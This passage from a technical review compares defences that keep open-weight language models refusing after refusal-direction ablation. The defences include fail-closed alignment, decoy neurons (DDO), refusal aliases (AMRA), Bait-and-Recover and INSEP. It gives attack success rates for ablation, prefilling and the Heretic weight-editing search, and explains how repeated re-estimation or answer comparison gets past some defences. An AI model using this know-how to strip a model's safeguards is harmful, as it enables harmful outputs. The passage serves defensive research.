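The toy model withstood the removal of its old directions but failed when their sum was removed. In an appendix, Coalson and Hong report a relevant test on four of the trained models. They removed one direction at a time, either the difference in means or a direction found by gradient search. The table compares the attack success rates with the average for the six jailbreaks.

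| Fail-closed model | Jailbreak prompts | Difference in means removed | Searched direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After training, the models gave harmful responses to an average of 2.5% of prompts across both kinds of removal. In the original models, removing one of these directions produced harmful responses to between 44% and 93% of prompts. If Coalson and Hong computed the directions on the trained models, removing a single sum of signals was not enough to stop most of them from refusing.

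They don't say which model they used to compute the directions for this test, but the results for Llama 3 suggest that it was the trained model. The first round of training searches the original model, so a direction computed from that model would probably be very similar to the first one on the list. Removing the whole list produced only 1% harmful responses, yet removing this one searched direction produced 17%. A direction from outside the list would explain the difference. It would also mean that the search had found part of the mechanism that kept the model refusing after all ten listed directions were removed.

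Training methods that never remove refusal directions sometimes did as well as fail-closed alignment. On Llama 3, fine-tuning the model to refuse after a harmful opening gave rates of 2% and 16%, almost the same as those of fail-closed alignment. Continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the numbers representing the input tokens, gave 0% and 13.5%. It averaged 5.5% across the four models, the best result of any defence except fail-closed alignment. Resistance to the removal of one direction is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that a model has learned the redundancy that fail-closed alignment aims for.

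DeepRefusal's results varied more between studies. Xie and colleagues found it weak on Llama 2 and almost perfect on Llama 3 when they computed a new direction. Coalson and Hong found the reverse, with at most 2.5% harmful responses on Llama 2 but 16% and 37.5% on Llama 3. The studies used different prompts and chose directions differently, and they may also have tested different trained models.

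The removal tests also stop after one fresh direction. An attacker with the weights could keep finding and removing directions, much as the training procedure does, but without retraining the model after each removal. Coalson and Hong's test of ten directions doesn't simulate this attacker, because those directions came from earlier stages of training. Removing each estimate separately can't show whether the finished models have several fresh directions that back each other up or depend on two that an attacker would have to remove together.

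Coalson and Hong tried removing neurons (individual units inside a layer) that were important on harmful prompts but not on benign ones. Three of the four original models answered at least 85% of harmful prompts after losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. The fail-closed models lost about 19% before they answered that many. This is evidence that the fail-closed models also resist another kind of internal damage, although refusals were identified by matching the beginnings of replies, which is less reliable than the judge used elsewhere in the study.

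### Direct removal and prompts can give different results

Many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, so training a model to keep refusing when that direction is removed is supposed to help defend against them. Coalson and Hong tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to refuse after harmful openings, and found that the reversed-word jailbreak suppressed its refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82% of prompts. Restoring that direction reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

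A model can nevertheless resist ablation but not jailbreak prompts, or the reverse. The fail-closed version of Gemma 2 9B gave no harmful responses when either direction was removed, but the reversed-word jailbreak still worked 21.5% of the time. When Llama 3 had latent adversarial training, jailbreak prompts worked only 2% of the time on average, but removing the difference-in-means direction produced harmful responses to 51.5% of prompts.

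The five fail-closed models were also vulnerable to prefilling, which succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, down from 49.6% for the original models. On Llama 3, the rate was 83.5% to 87.5%, depending on how many words of the reply the attacker supplied, even though that model still refused 99% of prompts after losing all ten directions on its list. Fail-closed alignment trains refusals only from the beginning of a reply, so its backup signals may do little once the model has started answering. DeepRefusal trains for that situation, and in Xie and colleagues' tests, prefilling succeeded on 0.4% of prompts for its version of Llama 3.

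## Planting false refusal directions

Adversarial training changes what a model relies on when it refuses, but other defences leave that mechanism alone and interfere with the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. Ablation removes whatever direction the attacker estimates, so if the estimate is wrong, it may remove something else and leave the model still refusing.

The most fully developed defence of this kind is Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), by Muhamed and colleagues. It plants a decoy direction along which activations on harmful and benign prompts differ greatly, so an estimator wrongly identifies it as the refusal direction, although refusal does not depend on it. The real refusal signal can still lie along a single direction, so a successful decoy is not evidence that a model has spread the signal.

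Computer security defenders have long used deception, setting up fake systems for intruders to attack and leaving decoy documents for them to steal. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) requires that the attacker be unable to tell the fake from the real thing, and that the deception still work after the attacker learns of it. Muhamed and colleagues accept the second requirement by assuming that the attacker knows DDO is in use.

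### How a decoy neuron works

Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. In the models that DDO targets, a neuron takes the dot product of the incoming activation with each of two input vectors, passes one result through a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the two together. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by this product, to the residual stream. DDO overwrites all three vectors in a few neurons so that both input vectors point along the refusal direction $r$ and the output vector points along a decoy direction $u$ perpendicular to $r$.

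If $a$ is the component of the incoming activation along $r$, the neuron adds

$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the stream. Here $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. For Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues used $\beta = 1.3$ and $s = 0.46$. With those values, $a = 1$ produces 0.47 units of decoy and $a = 4$ produces 9.5, so a signal four times as strong gives a response about 20 times as large. When $a = -4$, the response is only 0.05. Harmful prompts tend to extend further along $r$ than benign ones, so they trigger much larger decoys, and the difference in means turns towards $u$.

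DDO picks the neurons with the shortest output vectors, because these normally affect the model least. In Llama 3 8B it edits nine neurons, one in each of layers 6 to 14. Some models do better if DDO adds the new vectors to the neuron's old ones instead of replacing them. Replacement almost eliminated refusal in Mistral 7B, for example, but in GLM-4 9B addition did much more harm. Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which works better, so they try both.

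### Optimising the decoys

Pointing the neurons in random directions perpendicular to $r$ is not enough. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of ablation only from 85.1% to 72.3%. DDO therefore adjusts the decoy directions by gradient descent on 128 harmful and 128 benign prompts, with the rest of the model frozen. The loss has four terms:

- The refusal term rewards refusals of harmful prompts.
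- The retention term keeps the model's predictions on benign prompts close to the original model's.
- The confusion term simulates the attack. It computes a new difference in means on the edited model, removes it, and penalises any resulting change in the output.
- The first-token term favours refusal words at the start of a reply, to rule out the mid-sentence refusals mentioned earlier.

Leaving out any one of the last three made the defence much weaker:

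| Version of DDO on Llama 3 8B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% |
| Random decoy directions | 72.3% |
| No confusion term | 43.2% |
| No first-token term | 41.8% |
| No retention term | 22.4% |
| Full method | 1.8% |

These figures are averages across three automated judges, two prompt sets and two ways of applying the ablation. A separate test with one judge and one form of the attack gave 42% for random decoys, so optimisation clearly helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

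In all these tests the attacker computes the direction on the defended model, so DDO does not depend on the attacker using an old estimate. It also does not depend on the attacker having too little data, because the decoy moves the true average, which more sampling cannot correct. When Muhamed and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 32 of each kind to 1,024, the attack's success rate stayed between 6% and 12%.

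### Why the refusal signal can survive

A misleading estimate may not protect refusal, because ablating the difference in means removes the whole average difference between harmful and benign prompts at the layer where the attacker measured it, including any refusal signal it contains.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for refusal and one for a decoy, and the model refuses when the first exceeds 3. Benign prompts give $(0, 0)$ and harmful prompts give $(5, 12)$. The attacker's unit vector is $(5, 12)/13$, which points mostly along the decoy coordinate. But removing it from $(5, 12)$ still leaves $(0, 0)$, so the model answers.

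The outcome changes if the two signals appear at different layers. Say an early layer writes the decoy, and a later layer recognises the request from other features and writes the refusal signal. The attacker measures a direction for each layer on the intact model, then removes all of them in one run. At the early layer, this deletes the decoy, so the activation at the later layer is $(5, 0)$ instead of $(5, 12)$. The attacker still removes $(5, 12)/13$ there, which leaves

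$$(5, 0) - \frac{25}{13} \cdot \frac{(5, 12)}{13} \approx (4.3, -1.8)$$

and the model refuses. The decoy has protected refusal because it was present during the measurement and absent during the attack.

The curved response of DDO's neurons should help in the same way. If ablation weakens the refusal signal at one layer, the decoys at later layers shrink by a larger factor, so the activations no longer match the directions the attacker measured.

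A linear decoy lacks this property. When Muhamed and colleagues added a fixed multiple of a decoy to every refusal signal, ablation succeeded 92% of the time. This matches the first version of the toy model, where the two signals always occur together and one direction captures both. Rotating the refusal direction also failed, as ablation still succeeded 68% of the time. They also tried editing the weights to spread the refusal direction across eight perpendicular ones, but abandoned this after poor early tests. The tests probably went poorly because a linear map turns one direction into another single direction, even if the new one has components along eight axes.

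Muhamed and colleagues recommend putting the decoys at or before the layers on which refusal depends. On Qwen3 8B, one form of ablation succeeded 80% of the time with decoys inside those layers and 35% with decoys before them. In Gemma 2 9B, putting decoys inside those layers also lowered the refusal rate from 93% to 68% before any attack, while putting them earlier left it unchanged.

### The overlap bound

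Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the attacker's directions can match the model's refusal directions. Each column of the contrast matrix $C$ is a difference between harmful and benign activations. The attacker removes the $k$ strongest singular directions of $C$. When the only column is the difference in means, this is ordinary ablation.

The overlap is the largest cosine similarity between a direction in the removed subspace and one in the refusal subspace. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction. For any contrast,

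$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\text{refusal content of } C}{\sigma_k(C)}$$

where the refusal content is the largest singular value of the part of $C$ that lies in the refusal subspace. With a single column this is exact, since the overlap is just the share of the column's length that lies in that subspace.

Now split $C$ into the part written by decoys and a residual containing everything else. Assume that the decoy directions are perpendicular to each other and to the whole refusal subspace. All the refusal content then belongs to the residual. Adding a residual with largest singular value $\rho$ can lower the $k$-th singular value of the decoy part, $\sigma_k$, by at most $\rho$. The bound becomes

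$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_k - \rho}$$

where $\rho_R$ is the refusal content and $\sigma_k$ must be greater than $\rho$. Each singular direction of the decoy part is a decoy mode, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th strongest. Stronger decoys lower the bound, while more refusal content raises it.

The assumption about perpendicular directions is only approximately true of DDO, which keeps each decoy perpendicular to one estimated refusal direction. If refusal also uses other directions, a decoy may overlap with them. Even a small overlap doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate, as the first version of the toy model shows. To link overlap to attack success, Muhamed and colleagues have to assume that compliance rises at most in proportion to the overlap.

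The bound also applies only to a fixed contrast. If the attacker removes some directions and measures again, the contrast changes and the original decoy strengths no longer limit the overlap. On Llama 3 8B, repeating this process raised the attack's success rate to as high as 65%.

### One strong decoy or several weaker ones

To withstand the removal of several directions, a model needs several strong decoy modes. Muhamed and colleagues define total strength as the square root of the sum of the squared mode strengths. If the total is $B$, the $k$-th strongest mode can have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$, which it reaches when $k$ modes share the strength equally.

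In this example, the total strength is 4, the residual has magnitude 1 and the refusal content is 0.6. If one mode has all the strength, the bound is $0.6/(4-1) = 0.2$ when the attacker removes one direction. If the attacker removes two, the second mode has no strength and the bound gives no protection. Four equal modes have strength 2 each, since $4 \times 2^2 = 4^2$. The bound rises to $0.6/(2-1) = 0.6$, but it holds when the attacker removes up to four directions.

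| Equal modes | Strength of each | Bound on overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.41 | none below 1 |

Ablation removes a share of the refusal signal equal to the square of its cosine similarity with the ablated direction. When the signal appears without its decoy, ablation removes at most 4% of it at a similarity of 0.2, but could remove 36% at 0.6.

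The effective decoy rank is the number of modes stronger than $\rho + \rho_R/\varepsilon$, the strength above which a mode keeps the overlap below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the example, a tolerance of 0.7 requires a strength above 1.86, so the concentrated design has rank 1 and the four-mode design has rank 4. A stricter tolerance of 0.25 requires a strength above 3.4, which leaves the concentrated design at rank 1 but reduces the four-mode design to rank 0.

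Adding decoy neurons does not necessarily add modes. If they all read the same refusal direction, their responses rise and fall together, and their combined output lies close to a single direction. To vary the responses, Muhamed and colleagues divided the neurons into groups and shifted each group's input direction by a different random amount.

Varying the readers spread the decoy responses only slightly. With four neurons reading the same direction, the two largest singular values of the responses were 339.0 and 2.33. With four varied readers, they were 82.6 and 5.59. The ratio between them fell from 145 to 15, but the stable rank with varied readers was only about 1.005, whereas an equal split would give 4. Total strength also fell sharply, although in theory it should stay constant.

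Two experiments on Llama 3 8B tested how well the decoys withstood the removal of several directions. The first used one to eight groups of varied readers. The second attacked a standard DDO model, whose neurons read the refusal direction itself. The table gives attack success rates.

| Directions removed | 1 varied group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | Standard DDO (separate test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
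| 1 | 10% | 21% | 27% | 14% | 4% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| 8 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 29% |
| 16 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 39% |

Increasing the number of groups from one to four weakened protection against removing one direction, as the theory predicts. It only slightly improved protection against removing 16 directions, with the rate falling from 5% to 2%. The results for eight groups don't follow the trend when one or eight directions are removed.

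Another odd result is that removing two directions worked less well than removing one, even with a single group. Removing more should eventually exhaust the decoys and reach the refusal signal. The larger edits may have damaged the model's replies, and success rates alone can't rule this out. The standard model behaved more as expected, and removing 32 directions succeeded 79% of the time, about the same as an attack with no defence. The difference between 39% and 2% at 16 directions shouldn't all be credited to varied readers, because the model with a single varied group was already at 5%.

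### Results across model families

DDO kept the average success rate of standard ablation below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. The last two columns show how often the models fully answered 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Ablation, no defence | Ablation, DDO | Harmless answered, no defence | Harmless answered, DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 1.8% | 94.8% | 91.6% |
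| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% | 5.0% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 8.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% |

On seven other models, with up to 24 billion parameters, the success rate was 1% to 8%. General ability fell slightly. For example, Llama 3's score on the MMLU knowledge test dropped from 68.1% to 66.8%.

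The perfect score on Mistral may not mean that the model's refusals survived ablation. Before any attack, a phrase-matching detector found refusals to 58% of harmful prompts in the original model but only 18% with DDO, yet compliance with direct harmful requests fell from 41% to 6%. Many of the DDO model's replies were apparently neither recognisable refusals nor harmful answers.

DDO's speed advantage also depends on whether the runs used to choose its settings are counted. One run takes about two minutes on one GPU, while the trained defences in the comparison take 1 to 15 hours. But Muhamed and colleagues made 30 runs per model to choose the settings, which took about an hour in total. They tried only three to five settings for each competing defence that they trained themselves, so the comparison may favour DDO.

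Heretic, the automated tool that searches for an effective weight edit, was a harder test. After 200 trials on Llama 3, it succeeded on 18% of prompts with DDO and 88.7% without. Against RepBend, which trains a model to reshape its activations on harmful prompts, it succeeded on 1.3%. In the same study, standard ablation succeeded against ReFAT on only 4.4% of prompts, but Heretic succeeded on 85.3%. Resistance to ablating one estimate of the refusal direction is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to a search over many edits.

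An attacker might also look for the altered neurons and disable them. Muhamed and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, each followed by ablation. None succeeded on more than 17% of prompts, compared with 80% for the undefended model. The decoy makes the altered neurons harder to find because the attacker no longer has an accurate refusal direction to compare them with.

### Refusal aliases

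Truong's defence, Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases (AMRA), moves the refusal signal to random directions and adjusts the rest of the model to recognise it there. Suppose a matrix is about to write $y$ to the residual stream, and $r$ is a refusal direction of length 1. In its simplest form, the edit changes the output to

$$y' = y - (r \cdot y)\,r + (r \cdot y)\,a$$

where $a$ is a random vector called an alias. If $y = (5, 2, 0)$, $r = (1, 0, 0)$ and $a = (0, 0, 1)$, the new output is $(0, 2, 5)$. The matrix has written the same amount of signal in a different place.

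Later layers would process this output incorrectly, so AMRA also edits the matrices that read from the stream. It runs the same prompts through the model with and without aliases to get pairs of altered and original activations, $h'$ and $h$. It then fits a matrix $M$ so that $h' + Mh'$ is close to $h$. Replacing each reading matrix $W$ with $W(I + M)$ makes its output on $h'$ close to the original output, $Wh$. The correction covers only the strongest few directions in the altered activations, so the aliases still add some noise.

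Both edits are linear, and DDO's experiments suggest that re-estimating the refusal direction can account for a linear change. Yet Truong computed a new direction on each defended model, and AMRA still helped. The aliases may differ between layers, which would make them hard to remove with one direction applied throughout the model. The linear edits that failed in Muhamed and colleagues' tests were attacked with a separate direction for each layer.

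Truong reports a refusal score, which is higher when the model retains more of its refusal behaviour:

| Model | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 10.03 | 5.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no defence | 7.12 | −16.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 |

AMRA prevented almost half of the loss on Llama and nearly two thirds on Gemma. We can't tell from these scores how many harmful prompts the ablated models answered. Undefended Llama, for example, kept a positive score after ablation, although the same model answered nearly all harmful prompts when Coalson and Hong ablated it. Truong also reports attack success rates of 1% to 2% for models with and without AMRA, but these must have been measured before ablation, since the attack worked on undefended Gemma.

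AMRA reduced performance much more on Gemma, where it replaced four directions per matrix instead of one. Gemma's accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell from 70.2% to 68.8%. Truong tested only one type of attack and acknowledges that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to find without making refusal itself stronger. Brugere and colleagues include AMRA in their comparison of defences on eight models.

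### A false signal that lasts one layer

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) presents a defence that corrupts the activation at one layer and repairs it at the next. It uses adapters, which are small trained additions to existing weight matrices. A bait adapter subtracts from the activation along the refusal direction, reducing the signal that an attacker can measure. A recovery adapter then reverses the change. If the refusal signal is 5, for instance, the bait adapter might subtract 4, so the attacker measures 1, and the recovery adapter adds the 4 back. The bait adapter also writes a tag at right angles to the refusal direction, which the recovery adapter can use as a separate signal.

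Training reduces the separation between harmful and benign prompts at the bait layers, keeps the bait above a minimum size, and brings the activations after recovery close to the original ones. The last objective alone would be easiest to meet with no bait, so it updates only the recovery adapters, while the other two update only the bait. The defence covers 15 to 21 layers. It trains alternate layers in two passes, then merges all the adapters into the model's weights.

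The evaluation used Heretic with 200 trials. It considered only edits that kept the KL divergence on harmless prompts at or below 0.10, so that an attacker couldn't succeed by badly damaging the model. The table gives the lowest refusal rate Heretic found, first across all its edits and then across only those with a separate direction for each layer.

| Model | Any edit, original | Any edit, defended | Separate directions, original | Separate directions, defended |
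|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 46% | 78% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5% | 67% | 22% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 82% | 3% | 82% |

The average across any edit rose from 16.25% to 71.75%. However, the defence made both Qwen models somewhat easier to attack with separate directions for each layer. There was still an overall gain because Heretic had done far better against the original Qwen models with one direction for the whole network. When the limit on KL divergence was 1.0, the defended average fell to 54%, compared with 3.75% for the originals.

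General ability changed little in most models, although Gemma 3 1B lost 3.9 percentage points on an instruction-following test. The evaluation used only Heretic's standard difference in means and did not compare the method with other defences.

It is less clear how the bait distorts the estimate. In Qwen3 4B, training reduced the separation at the bait layers by 26% to 46%. But ablation uses the direction of the difference in means, not its length, and the direction can stay the same when the difference shrinks. To protect refusal, the bait probably has to change the direction as well as shrink the difference, and the separation score doesn't measure direction.

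### False answers after ablation

Russinovich's own defence is designed to make a model unreliable after ablation removes its refusal. Like DDO, it simulates ablation during training. It rewards plausible but wrong answers to hazardous requests while the simulated ablation is active, and ordinary behaviour otherwise.

A small experiment on Qwen3 14B showed that training can make a behaviour depend on whether the model has been attacked. Russinovich trained the model to produce a harmless marker phrase on certain prompts. When the training used simulated ablation, the marker appeared in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of replies before the attack and 0.14% afterwards.

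The full defence met its targets on seven of eight models. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained an error that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. Nothing in an answer marks the error, but an attacker can compare many answers to the same request. Comparing 64 answers per request recovered a fully usable procedure on 8.3% of the prompts tested on Qwen3 14B, and more often on some other models.

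### Keeping the original model private

Misleading an attacker about a defended model achieves little if the attacker can download the undefended version and ablate that instead. Truong therefore intends developers to use AMRA before they first release a model. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the original model, as does Russinovich. Their experiments test the methods on models whose originals are already public, so the methods cannot protect those models in practice.

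Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms and other distributors could also apply DDO to the models they pass on, including the many modified versions users upload. This would protect a model only if no unprotected copy were available elsewhere. A developer can ensure this when first releasing a model, but a platform usually cannot if the model is already in circulation.

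## Making harmful and benign prompts hard to separate

Brugere and colleagues propose INSEP, a defence that fine-tunes a model until its activations on harmful and benign prompts overlap along the estimated refusal direction. The fine-tuning also trains the model to keep refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. A decoy, by contrast, gives the attacker a large difference between harmful and benign activations, but refusal does not depend on that difference.

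Preserving this behaviour is hard because a model must represent some difference between the requests it refuses and those it answers. Linear concept erasure, which removes every linear trace of a distinction, would therefore probably remove refusal as well. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, tried to weaken the separation between harmful and benign prompts by compressing some of a model's internal vectors into fewer dimensions. With one version of their defence, the model could no longer answer many prompts in tests of mathematics, summarising and database queries, which differed from its fine-tuning data.

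### The separability score

INSEP measures how far each activation extends along the difference in means. Let $m_H$ and $v_H$ be the mean and variance of these positions for harmful prompts, and $m_B$ and $v_B$ the same for benign ones. The separability score is

$$d = \frac{(m_H - m_B)^2}{v_H + v_B}$$

If harmful prompts have a mean of 10, benign prompts have a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 4, the score is $100/8 = 12.5$. If training moves the harmful mean from 10 to 1, the score falls to $1/8 = 0.125$. Training could also reach 0.125 by keeping the means at 10 and 0 and raising both variances to 400. Shrinking all the activations would not lower the score, because halving every position divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

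INSEP recomputes the difference in means on every training batch, so the estimate is always current. It calculates the score at every layer, but by default the loss includes only the layer with the highest score.

### Training on the easiest prompts to separate

A score based on averages can be 0 even when a direction separates harmful from benign prompts. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have positions around 5 along some direction, the other half around −5, and benign prompts around 0, with a variance of 1 within each of these three groups. The harmful and benign means are both 0, so the score is 0. But a model could refuse whenever the position is above 3 or below −3, and its refusal would then still depend on a single direction.

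INSEP guards against this by choosing its training prompts adversarially. At each step it draws 128 harmful and 128 benign prompts, then trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. In the example, it could pick the harmful prompts around 5 and leave out those around −5. This selection scores at least about $5^2/(1+1) = 12.5$, so the loss now penalises the hidden signal.

To make the selection, INSEP first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the benign average. It has to fix this axis before making the selection because activations have more dimensions than the batch has prompts, so some direction will perfectly separate almost any two groups of prompts.

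Once the prompts are sorted along this axis, the most separable selection from each class is always a run of consecutive prompts. A batch of 128 contains 65 runs of 64, which leaves $65^2 = 4{,}225$ pairs of runs to compare. An exhaustive search would have to consider about $10^{37}$ subsets of each class.

### Preserving refusals and answers

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 4\,\frac{d}{d_0} + 4\,\mathcal{R} + 2\,\mathcal{C} + 2\,\mathcal{P}$$

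where $d_0$ is the separability before training. The other three terms are ordinary training losses. $\mathcal{R}$ rewards the original model's own refusals of harmful prompts, and $\mathcal{C}$ rewards its own answers to benign ones. $\mathcal{P}$ rewards refusing a harmful prompt after a compliant opening, which INSEP draws from a pool of 86. The training data leave out cases where the original model answered a harmful prompt or refused a benign one, so INSEP does not teach the model to repeat those mistakes. Training takes 150 steps and changes only a small adapter, which the developer can merge into the weights.

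Brugere and colleagues infer that refusal must then depend on structure that survives removal of the estimated direction. If harmful and benign prompts overlap along that direction, a model that relied on it alone would confuse them. The behavioural losses penalise that confusion, so a model that does well on the whole objective must be using other information. The argument does not establish what that information is or how many directions carry it.

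### What training does to the activations

Brugere and colleagues measured the effect at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B. They report AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along a direction than a random benign one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The harm score after each attack runs from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer.

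| Measurement | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC along the difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC along the whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after removing the difference in means | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after removing the whitened direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

The difference in means no longer separates harmful and benign prompts in the defended model, but a whitened direction still separates them almost perfectly. The whitened direction gives more weight to small differences that are consistent across prompts. Removing it barely affected the model's refusals, so refusal does not seem to depend on it.

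Brugere and colleagues think the whitened direction reflects the prompt's content rather than the decision to refuse. It already separates harmful from benign prompts at the first layer of the undefended model, before the model could have done much to choose a response. Earlier work by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, makes this plausible. They found that activations at the end of the user's request clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, clustered mainly by whether the model refused.

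Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it as no. The parallel with INSEP is imperfect because Brugere and colleagues measured separability at the end of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal had the stronger influence. Adding the harmfulness direction could also cause refusals, so information about content may well affect the decision to refuse.

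INSEP made the attacker's estimate less stable, but far from random. In the undefended model, refusal directions computed from separate sets of 300 prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In the defended models, the average was about 0.8 but varied widely. An attacker would therefore often find roughly the same direction from different sets of prompts, but the model would still refuse after the attacker removed it.

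In a separate test with four training runs, INSEP reduced the average gap between harmful and benign prompts from 2.13 to 0.09 by step 150 and increased the standard deviation along the direction from 0.39 to 1.33. Even after 900 steps, a linear classifier could separate the two classes with an AUC of 0.996.

### Which parts of the loss matter

Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed. The table shows harm averaged over five attacks and the share of replies that directly addressed the request.

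| Version | Average harm | Direct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.504 | 98.7% |
| Full INSEP | 0.056 | 99.5% |
| Random choice of prompts and layers | 0.069 | 98.6% |
| No refusal loss | 0.121 | 98.5% |
| No loss for refusing after a compliant opening | 0.157 | 98.9% |
| No separability loss | 0.252 | 99.2% |
| No separability loss, random choice | 0.262 | 99.4% |
| No loss for answering benign prompts | 0.031 | 57.7% |

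The version trained with only the three behavioural losses, without the separability loss or the adversarial choice, still achieved more than half of the total reduction in harm. Training a model on its own refusals, some of them after a compliant opening, therefore accounts for much of INSEP's success. This is consistent with Coalson and Hong's results on Llama 3, where fine-tuning the model to refuse after a harmful opening protected it from ablation about as well as fail-closed alignment did.

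The separability loss still made a large difference. Against ordinary ablation, harm was 0.801 for the undefended model, 0.430 with only the behavioural losses and 0.052 with full INSEP. Choosing prompts adversarially helped much less. With randomly chosen prompts, harm against ordinary ablation was 0.110, and average harm was almost as low as with the full method. Training may rarely produce the kind of hidden signal shown in the example with positions at 5 and −5, or a random batch may be enough to discourage it.

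### Why harm alone rewards broken models

The last version in the table had the lowest average harm but was the least useful. It directly addressed only 57.7% of requests and refused 29% of harmless ones. Anyone comparing these versions by harm alone would choose it over full INSEP.

The harm score comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their rubric for a reply is

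$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues wanted to stop researchers from counting gibberish as a successful jailbreak, so an incoherent reply scores 0, just as a refusal does. That makes sense for judging an attack. For judging a defence, it means that a model can earn a perfect score by losing the ability to answer anything.

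Several defences in the comparison came close to this. Latent adversarial training reduced harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless prompts. AMRA, which moves the refusal signal to random directions, had an average harm of 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 17% of the model's replies were direct.

Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with measures of usefulness:

$$\text{composite} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence}, \text{directness}, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_0}\right)$$

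Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and $\text{MMLU}_0$ is the undefended model's score on the MMLU knowledge test. The composite uses the lowest of the three behavioural measures, so fluent writing cannot make up for constant refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, AMRA had an average harm of only 0.063, but its directness was 0.527 and it kept 85% of the original MMLU score. Its composite is about $0.937 \times 0.527 \times 0.85 = 0.42$, lower than the undefended model's 0.47.

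The behavioural measures seem to describe each model before an attack. If an attack ruins a model's replies, harm will be low and the composite will not show why. This should be less common because the attacks penalise edits that greatly change the model's predictions on benign prompts.

### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six published defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Besides latent adversarial training, AMRA and ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed, the comparison included:

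- **ART.** Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, proposed adding ablation to the training objective. They designed ART to reinforce another defence and reported that it cut attack success by 10% to 20%. Here it had to work alone.
- **Representation rerouting.** This method changes a model's internal representations of harmful content so that they no longer lead to harmful replies. Its developers mainly had jailbreaks in mind.
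- **Booster.** This defence targets harmful fine-tuning.

Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first, ordinary ablation, removes one direction, and the second, affine concept editing, removes the same direction and adds an offset. The third removes several local directions found with a self-organising map, and the fourth is Heretic's automated search. The fifth is prefilling. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each model and measured harm on prompts that were in neither the training data nor the attacks' prompt sets.

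| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
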